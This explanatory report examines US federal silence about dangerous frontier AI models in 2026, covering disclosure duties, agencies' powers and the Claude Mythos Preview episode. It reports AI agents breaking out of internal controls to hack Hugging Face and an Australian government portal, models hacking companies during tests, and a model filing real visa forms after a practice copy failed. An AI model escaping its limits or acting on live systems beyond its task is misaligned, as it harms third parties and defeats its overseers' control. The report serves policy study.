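# Federal silence about dangerous AI systems in the United States: who must disclose, who may act, and what the law leaves out

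## What does federal silence about a dangerous AI system consist of?

Federal silence about a dangerous AI system means that the United States government issues no public finding, decision or rule after a company claims that its own model is dangerous, or after a model does something harmful. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that its model Mythos was extremely adept at finding security flaws, as Gold recounts in *AI regulation is a mess, and Anthropic is caught in the crosshairs*. In July OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said that some of its AI agents (models that take actions on a computer with little supervision) had got past its internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic has also reported that some of its models hacked into three companies during security tests. Merken and Scarcella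 (2026) describe these events in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* and found no general federal duty to disclose them.

"Silence" here means only that the public got no official answer, whatever officials were saying or doing in private. During this period, the government restricted two of Anthropic's models, signed an agreement with the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, and set up a task force.

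### The terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Capability is hard to define in law, so legislators usually go by the amount of computation used in training. New York's RAISE Act, a state law whose main duties begin on 1 January 2027, sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). This is an imperfect measure of danger, since a later model may reach the same ability with less computation. The developer is the company that trains the model and decides whether to release it.

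Developers use models inside the company to write code or run experiments before the public can use them, and sometimes never release them. A legal duty that starts at release does not cover this use, called internal deployment, or the testing that comes before it.

When a developer releases a model, it commonly publishes a system card, which describes how it tested the model and what risks it found. System cards are often the best public evidence about a dangerous capability. But the company that writes the card also wants to sell the model, and no general federal law specifies which alarming results the card must include.

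An incident is an event in which a model causes harm, acts without authorisation or escapes the limits set for it. Federal agencies have begun to use a narrower term. In October 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued voluntary guidance titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's name for advanced AI. The guidance defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator imposed. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action, so the definition excludes cases in which a model follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page.

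National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* distinguishes a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a case that has little to do with hacking. Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it. Over May and August, it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised, but the episode looks very much like a control incident.

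A dangerous capability is something harmful that a model could do. A developer may discover it in testing long before the model harms anybody. Most existing disclosure law is triggered by harm, so it barely covers capabilities.

### Telling the government, the victim and the public

Reporting means telling a government body, usually in confidence. Notification means telling the person or organisation that the model harmed or put at risk, and disclosure means telling the public. NIST, NSA and CISA treat the three separately in their ten practices, and the events of 2026 support this distinction, because a company can keep one audience well informed while failing to inform another.

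OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack and allowed a third-party investigation. But according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), after OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, it waited a month to tell the Australian government and then emailed a general public inbox. Because the victim was a government, the late email was a failure of both notification and reporting. Google did not tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test until nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

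Delay can also build up before a company knows it has anything to disclose. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia Police Department in July. According to Hoefer, Anthropic detected it in late September and the department heard of it in early October. Most of the delay came before detection, so a deadline counted from discovery would have done little to inform the police sooner.

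Federal silence can also be the lack of a public answer from the government itself, which a developer cannot supply even if it has promptly told everyone. An answer might be a finding that a model is or is not dangerous, a decision to restrict it, or a new rule. The European Union's AI Office gave one in the Hugging Face case when it judged OpenAI's report to it insufficient and opened an investigation. The nearest federal equivalent in the United States came after the visa applications, when the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), an interagency task force that President Trump announced on 4 October 2026, warned AI companies that it would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrective action. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, adds that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting that week. The warning was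 public and responded to a real event, but it was addressed to the whole industry and did not change any company's legal position.

### Four things called silence

Critics of the government use the one word for situations that have different causes and would need different remedies.

A developer that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it if there is no data breach, investor impact, consumer harm or trigger in industry-specific law, as Merken and Scarcella explain. A federal agency may then stay silent because it never learned of the problem, and only new law would reliably change that.

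A rule may also exist and go unenforced. Clear examples involving a frontier developer are hard to find. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* reports the closest one, in which the SI Force encouraged regulators not to take enforcement action against companies whose defences AI-driven attacks overwhelm. That would spare the companies attacked rather than the developers of the models, and the request does not show that any agency has dropped a case.

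Until a court rules on a case in which an AI system acted by itself, the lack of prosecutions is weak evidence that officials are ignoring such conduct, because the law may not cover it. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal statute against hacking, requires proof that somebody intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or exceeded the access they had. Fischer and Presta doubt that anyone meets that description when an AI system acts by itself. Merken and Scarcella see more room for a prosecution, because the Justice Department could argue that the company recklessly or knowingly allowed the misconduct.

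In other cases the government investigates and publishes nothing. SOFX's *Trump signs AI order putting NSA at center* reports that the NSA runs classified tests to decide whether a model is powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model" under the voluntary federal framework for early access. People outside the government cannot tell whether the results are reassuring or alarming.

Finally, the government may act in private. In June 2026 it banned the export of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning of a jailbreak, a way around a model's guardrails. The ban barred even some of Anthropic's own employees from using them. Anthropic said the government gave it no specific details of the national security concern, and a source close to the company told CNN that Anthropic at first had 90 minutes to pull the models. The Commerce Department did not respond to CNN's questions.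 Gold's account shows that this silence was only partial, since the administration openly called the model a security risk and David Sacks, a Trump adviser, defended the decision online. Critics wanted the government's reasoning. Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of government procurement law, accepted that national security calls for discretion but objected to "the absence of any meaningful process".

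### What binds a company and what does not

How much a federal answer matters depends on the legal instrument behind it. A statute, which Congress passes, ranks highest among the instruments at issue here. It can bind private companies directly, courts enforce it, and a president cannot repeal it alone.

Agency rules also bind companies, but only within the power that a statute has given the agency. One rule that already affects AI comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. It requires public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors. The company makes that determination itself, and the rule does not cover developers without public investors.

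An executive order ranks below a statute. Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission* describes it as a directive from the president to officials within the executive branch. It can place duties on a private company only if a statute already grants the power to do so. The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, gives the Treasury, War and Homeland Security departments 60 days to act on the deployment of frontier models. It only requests that developers provide early access to their models, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported. Policy that rests on presidential authority is also easy to undo. The Trump administration, for example, rolled back the Biden-era mandatory safety reporting thresholds.

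The lowest tier is the voluntary commitment. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord with Trump on 29 September 2026. Trump has called it "morally binding". The Accord commits the companies to find and fix safety problems but does not require them to inform regulators or set reporting deadlines (Delo, *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*). The SI Force has since given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026), and the independent committee that will judge compliance should meet by 31 January 2027 (iDNES.cz, *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, 2026). A company that missed either date would break a promise but would not, for that reason alone, break the law.

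Agency guidance such as the October practices is also voluntary, though legal duties can apply alongside it. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, organisations must meet any legal obligations they have to report cyber incidents to CISA, but sharing information about control incidents and near-misses is voluntary.

This ranking understates the pressure the government can apply. Hashim and colleagues write that a bill requiring federal approval before release would "in effect" formalise what the administration already does. The Pentagon had also labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the two disagreed over guardrails for military use. A company with that experience may well treat a polite request as an order. But this pressure falls on one company at a time and gives the public no right to learn what the company told the government.

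### Which agencies can compel a developer

Six federal bodies come up repeatedly in disputes over dangerous models. Few can compel a developer to do anything, and those that can must use powers that Congress granted for other purposes.

| Body | What it does | Can it compel a developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce Department | It tests AI models and helps write voluntary guidance. | No. |
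| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce Department | It runs export controls and surveys the defence industrial base. | Yes, within those two fields. |
| Office of the National Cyber Director, White House | It advises the president on cybersecurity and coordinates the agencies' work. | No. |
| CISA, Department of Homeland Security | It helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure from cyberattack. | Only where a law on cyber incidents already applies; it has no general power over AI models. |
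| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | It enforces consumer protection law against unfair or deceptive practices. | Yes; it can demand information and bring cases under that law. |
| SI Force | It coordinates federal AI policy and is designing a system for developers to report incidents. | No. |

CAISI has the most direct knowledge of the models but cannot require access to them. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though writers on the pending bills still use the old name. Delo puts the center's annual budget at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

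The FTC can give companies' voluntary promises some legal weight after the fact. A company that conceals known dangers, or makes claims about its safeguards that prove inaccurate, may be deceiving consumers, and the commission can pursue it for that. But the commission can act only against a misleading claim or an unfair practice, and silence about a capability may be neither.

The SI Force has the highest profile of the six and the least settled position. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and he and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run its working group on the Accord. In October the task force said that developers "must immediately disclose" incidents, but it had no statute to back this requirement. It is not a regulator, and CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* describes it as a group of advisers. Its members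 can still use the powers of their own offices.

### The position in December 2026

As of 4 December 2026, no federal statute requires a developer to report a dangerous capability to the government before releasing a model. Merken and Scarcella found no general duty of public disclosure in September, and Delo wrote in November that there was no federal law or regulation requiring AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Fischer and Presta wrote slightly more cautiously on 30 November that no federal law "clearly" requires companies to report breakouts.

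General laws require disclosure in some cases. Besides the SEC's rule for public companies, federal statutes require certain health care and finance firms to tell individuals or regulators when personal information is compromised, and all 50 states have their own breach notification laws. These laws apply only after an incident has happened, so they don't cover a test result showing that an unreleased model could break into a bank. California already has a law aimed specifically at frontier developers, and New York and Illinois will follow in January, but state laws cannot fill the federal gap for the whole country.

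Congress had not required developers to report safety incidents either. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), published on 4 December, lists mandatory incident reporting among the leading proposals and finds no clear consensus on which ideas could reach final legislation. On the same day, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious frontier AI bills, one of them still a discussion draft. Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary building the SI Force's reporting system, said in November that there had been progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents. Those standards would bind developers only if an agency imposed them under authority from Congress.

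## How did federal agencies respond when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it had decided not to release to the public. Over the next eight weeks federal officials discussed the model with banks, other AI companies and Anthropic, mostly in private. The episode is a useful test of the charge of federal silence because the US government clearly took the announcement seriously, and another government published its own assessment of the model within about a week.

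### What Anthropic claimed and what it held back

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Many were zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers.

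Anthropic's examples included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

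Anthropic published a system card and the technical details of some flaws that developers had already fixed. For many others it published only a cryptographic hash, a code calculated from a document, which would let anyone check later that Anthropic had not changed the document. Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that 99 per cent of the flaws were still unpatched. Withholding the details kept them from attackers, but outsiders had to take most of the headline count of flaws on trust.

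Anthropic called the restricted release Project Glasswing. It gave the model to eleven outside partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could look for flaws in their own systems. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use. It said it wanted better safeguards before offering models of this class widely. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that no regulator could have required the restriction or stopped Anthropic from releasing the model widely.

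### Whether the government knew beforehand

Accounts conflict on whether Anthropic told the government before it told the public. Julie Guirado, who runs the Center for Humane Technology, wrote in Persuasion (2026) that no regulator had advance notice and that policymakers heard about the model only after Anthropic had decided on its plan. She gave no source for this.

There is better evidence that Anthropic discussed the model with federal officials, although much of it comes from the company. The announcement mentioned ongoing discussions with US officials about the model's offensive and defensive abilities. A source close to the matter told Reuters that Anthropic had briefed senior officials before the release, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)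 reports that an Anthropic official said CISA and the Commerce Department had been briefed, and The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* places those briefings before the announcement. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, then confirmed on the record that the company had briefed the administration.

A conference call offers some evidence from outside Anthropic about whether officials knew of Mythos before its announcement. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other technology bosses about the security of AI models a week before the release, according to a CNBC report relayed in The Star's *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026). Senior officials were evidently already worried about AI security, but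 this does not prove that they knew about Mythos. A *Wall Street Journal* article, reprinted as Mint's *How Anthropic's mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, describes an April call on which Vance voiced alarm about models such as Mythos, following a White House briefing. If this was the same call, the White House had its briefing before the announcement. But the calls may have been separate, because the guest lists differ and TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* puts Vance's call in the week later in April when news broke that unauthorised users had got into Mythos.

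Guirado is right in the narrow sense that a briefing to CISA or the Commerce Department did not notify a regulator that could have refused permission. Her wider claim, that policymakers heard at the end along with everyone else, has much weaker support than the account that Anthropic briefed them first.

### The Treasury and the Federal Reserve

The fastest federal response reported in the press came on the day of the announcement, when Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, summoned the heads of the largest banks to the Treasury at short notice. They wanted to make sure that the banks knew about the risk and were protecting their systems. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), the group included the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. Many of them were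 already in Washington for another meeting.

The public learned of the meeting two days later, from anonymous sources. The Federal Reserve declined to comment and the Treasury did not respond. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, confirmed it on Fox News. He said the government was taking every step it could, including Anthropic's agreement to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". His account makes the limited release sound like an arrangement with the government, whereas Anthropic had presented it as its own decision.

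Mueller (2026) reports in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* that Bessent's interest came from banks' warnings that advanced models could expose the Federal Reserve's payment systems. One of these systems, Fedwire, carried more than $283 trillion in transfers in the first quarter of 2026, and private alternatives could not handle all of that volume if Fedwire failed.

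In a public speech on 1 May, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that Mythos sped up the detection of vulnerabilities, which could help both banks and attackers. She also acknowledged the April meeting and said that banks of all sizes had expressed concern about access to the model. Of the federal statements in this period, hers came closest to addressing the substance of Anthropic's claim. But in the passages that *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026) quotes, she cited no government test and announced no new requirement. She said only that regulators would continue to consider how to supervise such tools.

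### Which agencies got to use the model

Several agencies wanted to use Mythos to look for weaknesses in government systems and in the industries they oversee, even though the Pentagon was still defending its "supply chain risk" label of Anthropic in court. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend and operate, had to tell them whether they could use it. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that OMB emailed agencies promising to look into the matter. Fortune (2026), relying on Bloomberg's reading of an OMB memo, goes further, reporting that the office was setting up protections so that departments including Defense, Treasury and Homeland Security could begin using a version of the model.

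Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Bessent met Amodei on 17 April. Afterwards the White House called the meeting "productive and constructive" in a statement, according to Axios' *Scoop: Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026). The statement mentioned shared approaches and protocols for the challenges of scaling the technology, but did not assess how dangerous Mythos was. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026) reports that President Trump said "I have no idea" when reporters asked him about the meeting.

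Agencies' access to Mythos did not match their responsibilities. By 21 April the NSA was using the model, even though it belongs to the department that had blacklisted Anthropic. CISA, the civilian agency best placed to turn a private warning into public advice, did not have access and declined to explain why. Axios noted that CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce. According to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026), CISA received full access only in June, and even then the Office of the National Cyber Director had not set clear parameters for using the model.

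### The White House's objection and the withdrawn order

At the end of April the White House moved from discussing the model to trying to control who had access to it. Anthropic wanted to add about 70 organisations to Project Glasswing, for a total of roughly 120. On 29 April *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the administration opposed this. It objected on security grounds and, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, out of concern that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without slowing the government's own access. Futurism notes that Anthropic denied the second point.

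An unnamed official made the objection public, and it did not last long, at least in its original form. By June about 200 firms had access, according to Fortune (2026). Officials may have changed their minds, since a source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had always worked closely with the government on expanding access.

The relationship could also sour quickly. Around the end of May, the administration threatened Anthropic with export controls. The White House said it had learned that an entity abroad with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had obtained access to Mythos. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) adds the other side's account that the customer was a global telecom company and that Anthropic cut it off without needing the threat. The public learned of the dispute only in mid-June, after the government had imposed export controls on two newer Anthropic models.

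Meanwhile, the White House was working on an executive order. One plan would have let agencies get around the Pentagon's designation and use Mythos, and officials took companies through draft guidance in private "table reads". The White House told Axios that any policy announcement would come from the president and that everything else was "pure speculation" (*Scoop: White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic*, 2026). By early May, officials were also weighing formal oversight of the most advanced models. Westword, citing *The New York Times*, describes a process in which the government would review a model's safety before approving its release.

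That would have been a large change for an administration that had opposed AI regulation, and it divided officials. Vance worried that small-town banks, hospitals and water plants could not withstand attacks by such models. Some of his colleagues thought the response was an overreaction, and others resented National Cyber Director Cairncross's control over it. Wiles wrote on X that innovators, "not bureaucracy", would drive safe deployment. The White House pulled the order on 21 May, and the one Trump signed in June set up only a voluntary review.

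### Britain published its test results

The British government responded early and publicly. Its testing body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), evaluated the model itself and had published the results by 14 April in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

AISI began with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a target system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. Each challenge tests a narrow skill, but a real attack combines many, so AISI had built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

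Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done even once. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Ten attempts are too few to measure the success rate precisely, but an attacker who can try repeatedly needs to succeed only once.

The test conditions favoured the model. AISI told it to attack and gave it access to the network, which had no defenders watching and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself once inside the network, but could not tell whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office-computing part, so the failure is little evidence of how it would handle the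 equipment.

A month later the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The official assessment made in April was already out of date in May, which gives governments good reason to repeat such tests but doesn't justify withholding the results.

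There is no sign that CAISI, the American counterpart, published anything comparable. Axios wrote in April that the center had "reportedly" been testing Mythos. *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) cited the British government's evaluation of the model and no American one. Kutler and Weldon's July review of the regulatory response covered the agreements under which developers submit models to CAISI but cited no CAISI result for Mythos. All of these accounts could have missed a short notice, so they are evidence that CAISI published nothing prominent, not proof that it published nothing.

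One American government, California's, did issue its own warning. On 28 April the state's cybersecurity centre published a bulletin, Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), which anyone may share. Small companies and town councils could therefore read it, although it misdated the model's release to 14 April.

### Whether Anthropic overstated the danger

Anthropic had commercial reasons to make its model sound formidable. It was considering investment offers at a valuation of more than $900 billion. One administration official accused it of using "fear tactics" to win allies in government. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, called the launch "very much a PR play", but added that the people panicking about its implications were right. David Sacks, who had often accused Anthropic of scaremongering, said that this time Anthropic's cyber claim was "more on the real side".

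The most concrete challenge came from Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE. Anthropic had showcased a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, that Mythos had found and exploited without human help. Fort showed that eight much smaller models could detect the same flaw, which weakens any claim that only a frontier model could recognise such a bug.

Fort's test does not show that the smaller models could have done what Mythos did. Fort was testing for a flaw that Anthropic had already found and described, and recognising a known flaw is much easier than searching an entire operating system without knowing whether it contains any. A model that flags the right code may also flag a lot of harmless code, which would make it far less useful to an attacker or a defender. Detecting a flaw is also different from exploiting it, and much of the alarm about Mythos concerned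 its ability to turn flaws into working attacks.

The British results are more direct evidence about that ability, because the model had to chain its attacks together to finish. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, took them as support for Anthropic's claims. They support the general claim that the model is unusually skilled at hacking, but they cannot confirm that it found thousands of flaws, or flaws in every major browser and operating system, because AISI checked neither claim.

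If Fort is right about the smaller models, the danger may be wider than Anthropic suggested, because restricting Mythos does nothing about models already available. Clark himself said that Mythos was not a "special model". He expected other companies to have similar systems within months, and freely downloadable Chinese models to match it within a year to a year and a half. A public federal assessment would have helped companies outside Project Glasswing, which needed to know how long they had to prepare.

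### Which kind of silence this was

Anthropic had briefed the government, probably before the announcement and certainly by mid-April, so ignorance does not explain the lack of a federal finding. No federal rule governed the release, so this is not a clear case of officials declining to enforce one. CAISI's reported testing, however, does fit the pattern of an agency that investigates and publishes nothing.

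The federal government acted mostly in private. Officials warned the largest banks, objected to new users and threatened export controls, and the public learned of each action afterwards from the press. Hassett and Bowman both spoke on the record about the risk, but neither told the public what the government had found out about the model or on what grounds it was deciding who could have it.

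## Why might an agency not answer a developer's claim in public?

When a developer says that its model is dangerous, a federal agency may have legal, practical or political reasons to say nothing. Officials rarely state these reasons. The White House did not respond to reporters' repeated requests about the federal procedure for testing frontier models, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The likely reasons have to be inferred from statutes, budgets, court records and officials' remarks on other subjects. Some of this evidence shows only that an agency was free to stay silent, not why it did.

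### No court could order an answer

The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute on how federal agencies make decisions, lets people sue over an agency's failure to act. Three Supreme Court cases show how narrow that right is.

In Heckler v. Chaney (1985), prisoners awaiting execution by lethal injection had told the Food and Drug Administration that using the drugs for executions broke federal drug law, and asked it to step in. The agency refused. The U.S. Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review a decision not to enforce, unless Congress has limited the agency's discretion and supplied a standard for judging it. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review of Actions Legally Committed to an Agency's Discretion* gives practical reasons for this presumption, including the many factors an agency must balance before it acts, such as whether a case deserves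 scarce staff.

The Court left open lawsuits against an agency that had abandoned its statutory duties altogether, but abandonment is hard to prove. In a brief about the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the U.S. Department of Justice defended an appeals court decision that applied Heckler to the commission's refusal to act and rejected a claim of abdication. *Reviewing Agency Inaction after Heckler v. Chaney* (Sunstein, 1985) set out several grounds on which courts could still review a failure to enforce the law or issue rules, but all of them assume there is a law that the agency is supposed to carry out.

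The second case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), dealt with a duty that did exist. Congress had told the Bureau of Land Management to keep certain land fit for preservation as wilderness, and an environmental group said that the bureau was letting off-road vehicles ruin it. The group lost because the statute set the goal but let the bureau decide how to meet it. The Supreme Court held that courts can compel action only where an agency "failed to take a discrete agency action that it is required to take".

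In Massachusetts v. EPA (2007), the Supreme Court ruled against the Environmental Protection Agency, which had refused a petition to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. It had done so partly because voluntary federal programmes already existed and partly because regulation might weaken the president's position in negotiations with developing countries. The Court held that it could review a refusal to make a rule, though with great deference, and that these reasons were inadequate. The Clean Air Act required the agency to regulate any pollutant from new cars that it judged to endanger public health or welfare, so the agency had to make that judgment or explain, on grounds the statute allowed, why it could not.

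The reasons that failed in 2007 resemble those officials now give for leaving AI to voluntary arrangements. But no statute directs an agency to judge whether a frontier model endangers the public, so a court would have no comparable duty to enforce. A developer's announcement is also not a petition for a rule. Anyone may file one, and the agency must normally give brief reasons if it refuses, but the petitioner would first have to find an agency with the power to make the rule.

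The law on this point is well settled, but it doesn't explain agencies' motives. Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve spoke about Mythos in May, and California's cybersecurity centre issued a bulletin about it, both without a court order.

### No agency is responsible for the model itself

Congress has mostly divided regulation by product and industry. A bank supervisor can ask whether a bank has fixed its software, and the Federal Trade Commission can ask whether a developer has misled its customers. Neither is responsible for deciding whether a model is safe to release, so each agency can answer for its own field and leave that question to somebody else.

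The federal response to Mythos looked much like this. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve dealt with the banks, and the Office of Management and Budget dealt with agencies' own use of the model. President Trump's June order did not give the general question to a regulator either. According to MeriTalk, which covers government technology, the order states that its testing framework does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. In October, Scott Kupor, vice chair of the SI Force, said the government would hold developers accountable through existing laws. He cited those on corporate responsibility and on product liability, which usually applies after somebody has been hurt.

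The gap in jurisdiction explains why no agency issued a ruling on Mythos, but an agency doesn't need jurisdiction over a model to publish a test of it. Britain's AI Security Institute, which is not a regulator, published its results within a week. And when the US government wanted to act against two other Anthropic models in June, it used its export control powers.

### The government may be unable to check the claim

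CAISI, the federal body best placed to test a model, has a budget of $15 million a year for both testing and standards work.

CISA is far larger. In November Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for it in the 2027 fiscal year, roughly $77 million more than in 2026, MeriTalk reported. CISA mostly helps others defend their networks, and the proposal set aside at least $5 million for AI-assisted security testing and similar work to help civilian agencies protect themselves. It also included more than $60 million to hire people for critical positions. CISA had lost over a third of its workforce by April, and even with more money it would not quickly replace people who know how to attack and defend networks.

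Kupor's remarks support the idea that the government struggles to check developers' claims. In October, six months after the Mythos announcement, he told CNBC that officials were "not just going to sit around and wait for the companies" to vouch for themselves, MeriTalk reported. But his task force was still considering how the government could verify safety claims independently.

Some claims also can't be tested. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. An evaluator can measure whether a model breaks into a network, but not whether that forecast is right. *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (Bode, 2026) calls the extinction claims unsubstantiated, though it accepts that automated hacking has reached a frightening new speed and scale. An official who shared Bode's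 view might see no point in answering claims about extinction, but would still have good reason to investigate claims about hacking.

The government does have some capacity to test AI models, however. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, records that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model before approving it for operational use. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of people and earlier models. These tests assess whether Claude is fit for the Pentagon's purposes, a narrower question than how dangerous it is to the public. The NSA also runs its own classified tests, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that his company had submitted its Astra model for federal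 review. A lack of staff could delay a test or make it less thorough, but it does not explain why the results of a finished test stay private.

### Secrecy law

The Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905, makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal certain business information that they learn through their work, unless another law authorises it. The Act covers a company's processes, operations, "style of work" and financial data as well as its trade secrets. An employee who breaks it faces a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal.

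An official who tests an unreleased model may learn how the developer trained it, where its safeguards fail and when the company plans to sell it. The law clearly protects some of this information. A test score is harder to classify because the government produced it, but only by using the company's confidential product. Since employees risk prosecution for revealing too much but not for revealing too little, a cautious official has reason to stay silent. This is an inference from the statute, and neither the Federal Reserve nor the Treasury cited the Act when reporters asked about their April meeting with the banks.

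The Act also leaves some room for publication. In Chrysler Corp. v. Brown (1979), the Supreme Court accepted that an agency's own regulations can authorise disclosure if Congress gave the agency power to issue them. An agency can also ask a developer for advance permission to publish a summary. A company can hardly claim that a capability is secret after announcing it in a press release.

Trade secrecy is least convincing as a reason to withhold the testing framework, because the framework is a procedure that applies to all the companies rather than one company's results. CBS News reported that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of the reviews, or even say who took part. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, wrote to the White House asking for the framework's release. Tim Harper, who works there, said the public had a right to know how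 the government interprets the law. Parts of the framework may be classified, but classification and the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act would be separate grounds for secrecy from the Trade Secrets Act.

### Opposition to regulation

The administration has been open about not wanting to regulate AI. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026), an Associated Press report, summed up the White House's position on regulation as "don't do it". Trump called the voluntary White House Accord "almost a constitution". He said he cancelled the first signing of his AI order in May because he did not want the federal government to slow down innovation.

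Competition with China is behind this. Trump has said that China "could not be happier" about Americans' opposition to new data centres. In October, Kupor said more broadly that there was "no magical kill switch" and that adversaries would keep developing the technology if the United States slowed down. He said the task force's goal was "to make sure that we continue to win", and to do so responsibly.

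Officials who think this way have a reason to avoid publishing a finding of danger. Once an agency has said that a model could cripple hospitals, people will ask what the government intends to do about it, and "nothing" would be hard to defend. The opposition to regulation is well documented, but the link to withheld findings is inferred, because these statements contain no mention of officials withholding an assessment to avoid pressure for new rules.

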